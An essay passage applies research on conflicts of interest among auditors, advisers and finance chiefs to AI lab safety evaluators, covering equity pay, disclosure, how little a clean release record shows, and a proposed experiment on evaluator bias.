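Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments, with real money, in which advisers could accept or decline an incentive that would give them a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict, or could choose to, declined the incentive more often so that they had nothing to disclose. OpenAI let recipients of its 2025 award choose between cash and shares. If it had also required safety staff to disclose their choice in their reports, more of them might have taken cash.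 The same requirement would do little to help Ines avoid a conflict if her lab offered her only equity.

Physicians and financial planners showed bias when they judged conflict-of-interest policies for their own field, according to Carnegie Mellon University. This is a reason for caution about letting a field write its own rules. If an AI lab's staff and directors all own shares in it, they may therefore underestimate how much those shares influence their judgment.

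### Applying the results to AI labs

None of these studies tested people who evaluate AI models, and some differences suggest that the problem could be worse at labs. An auditor who approves false accounts may lose a licence, and Feng and colleagues found that finance chiefs involved in manipulation bore substantial legal costs. An evaluator who reads an ambiguous test result too favourably faces little legal risk. Equity is also a large part of many AI researchers' pay, while auditors are not allowed to hold shares in their clients. But many safety researchers chose the work because they fear what AI could do, which may give them a stronger motive for candour than most finance chiefs have. The experiments suggest only that sincerity is not enough, since the agents were wrong even when they were trying to be accurate.

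Mistakes are also harder to detect at AI labs. Investigators can re-examine a company's books to establish what it earned, and Ellul and Yerramilli could measure about a dozen bad trading days a year for each bank they studied. A lab may release only a few major models a year. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of disaster at 1% per release when the true figure is 3%. The chance of 20 releases without a disaster is 82% at the lower risk and 54% at the higher one, so a clean record would do little to show whether the evaluator had been too optimistic. Researchers would have to judge the quality of the evaluator's reasoning, and Moore and colleagues found bias in ambiguous judgements.

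People lean towards whoever they work for, and this is the finding that best applies to AI labs. It appears in experiments that assigned roles at random, and it fits the field evidence that finance chiefs give in to chief executives. The effect of equity is less certain. Call and colleagues found a worrying pattern but did not prove that equity caused it. The experiment that varied pay found no significant effect, but only a few dollars were at stake. The evidence is therefore stronger for moving decisions about evaluators' pay and dismissal away from the people they check than for any particular estimate of what paying them in cash would achieve.

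Labs could test the question directly by copying the experiment on auditors. They could give evaluators identical test results from an unnamed model, tell half of them that it was their own lab's next release and the other half that it was a competitor's, and ask whether it was safe to release. Comparing evaluators with large and small equity holdings would indicate whether equity widened the gap between the two groups' answers, although people with large and small holdings might differ in other ways. The study would need about 230 evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the auditors'. Few labs have that many, so several would have to run the study together, or each evaluator would have to judge both kinds of model.
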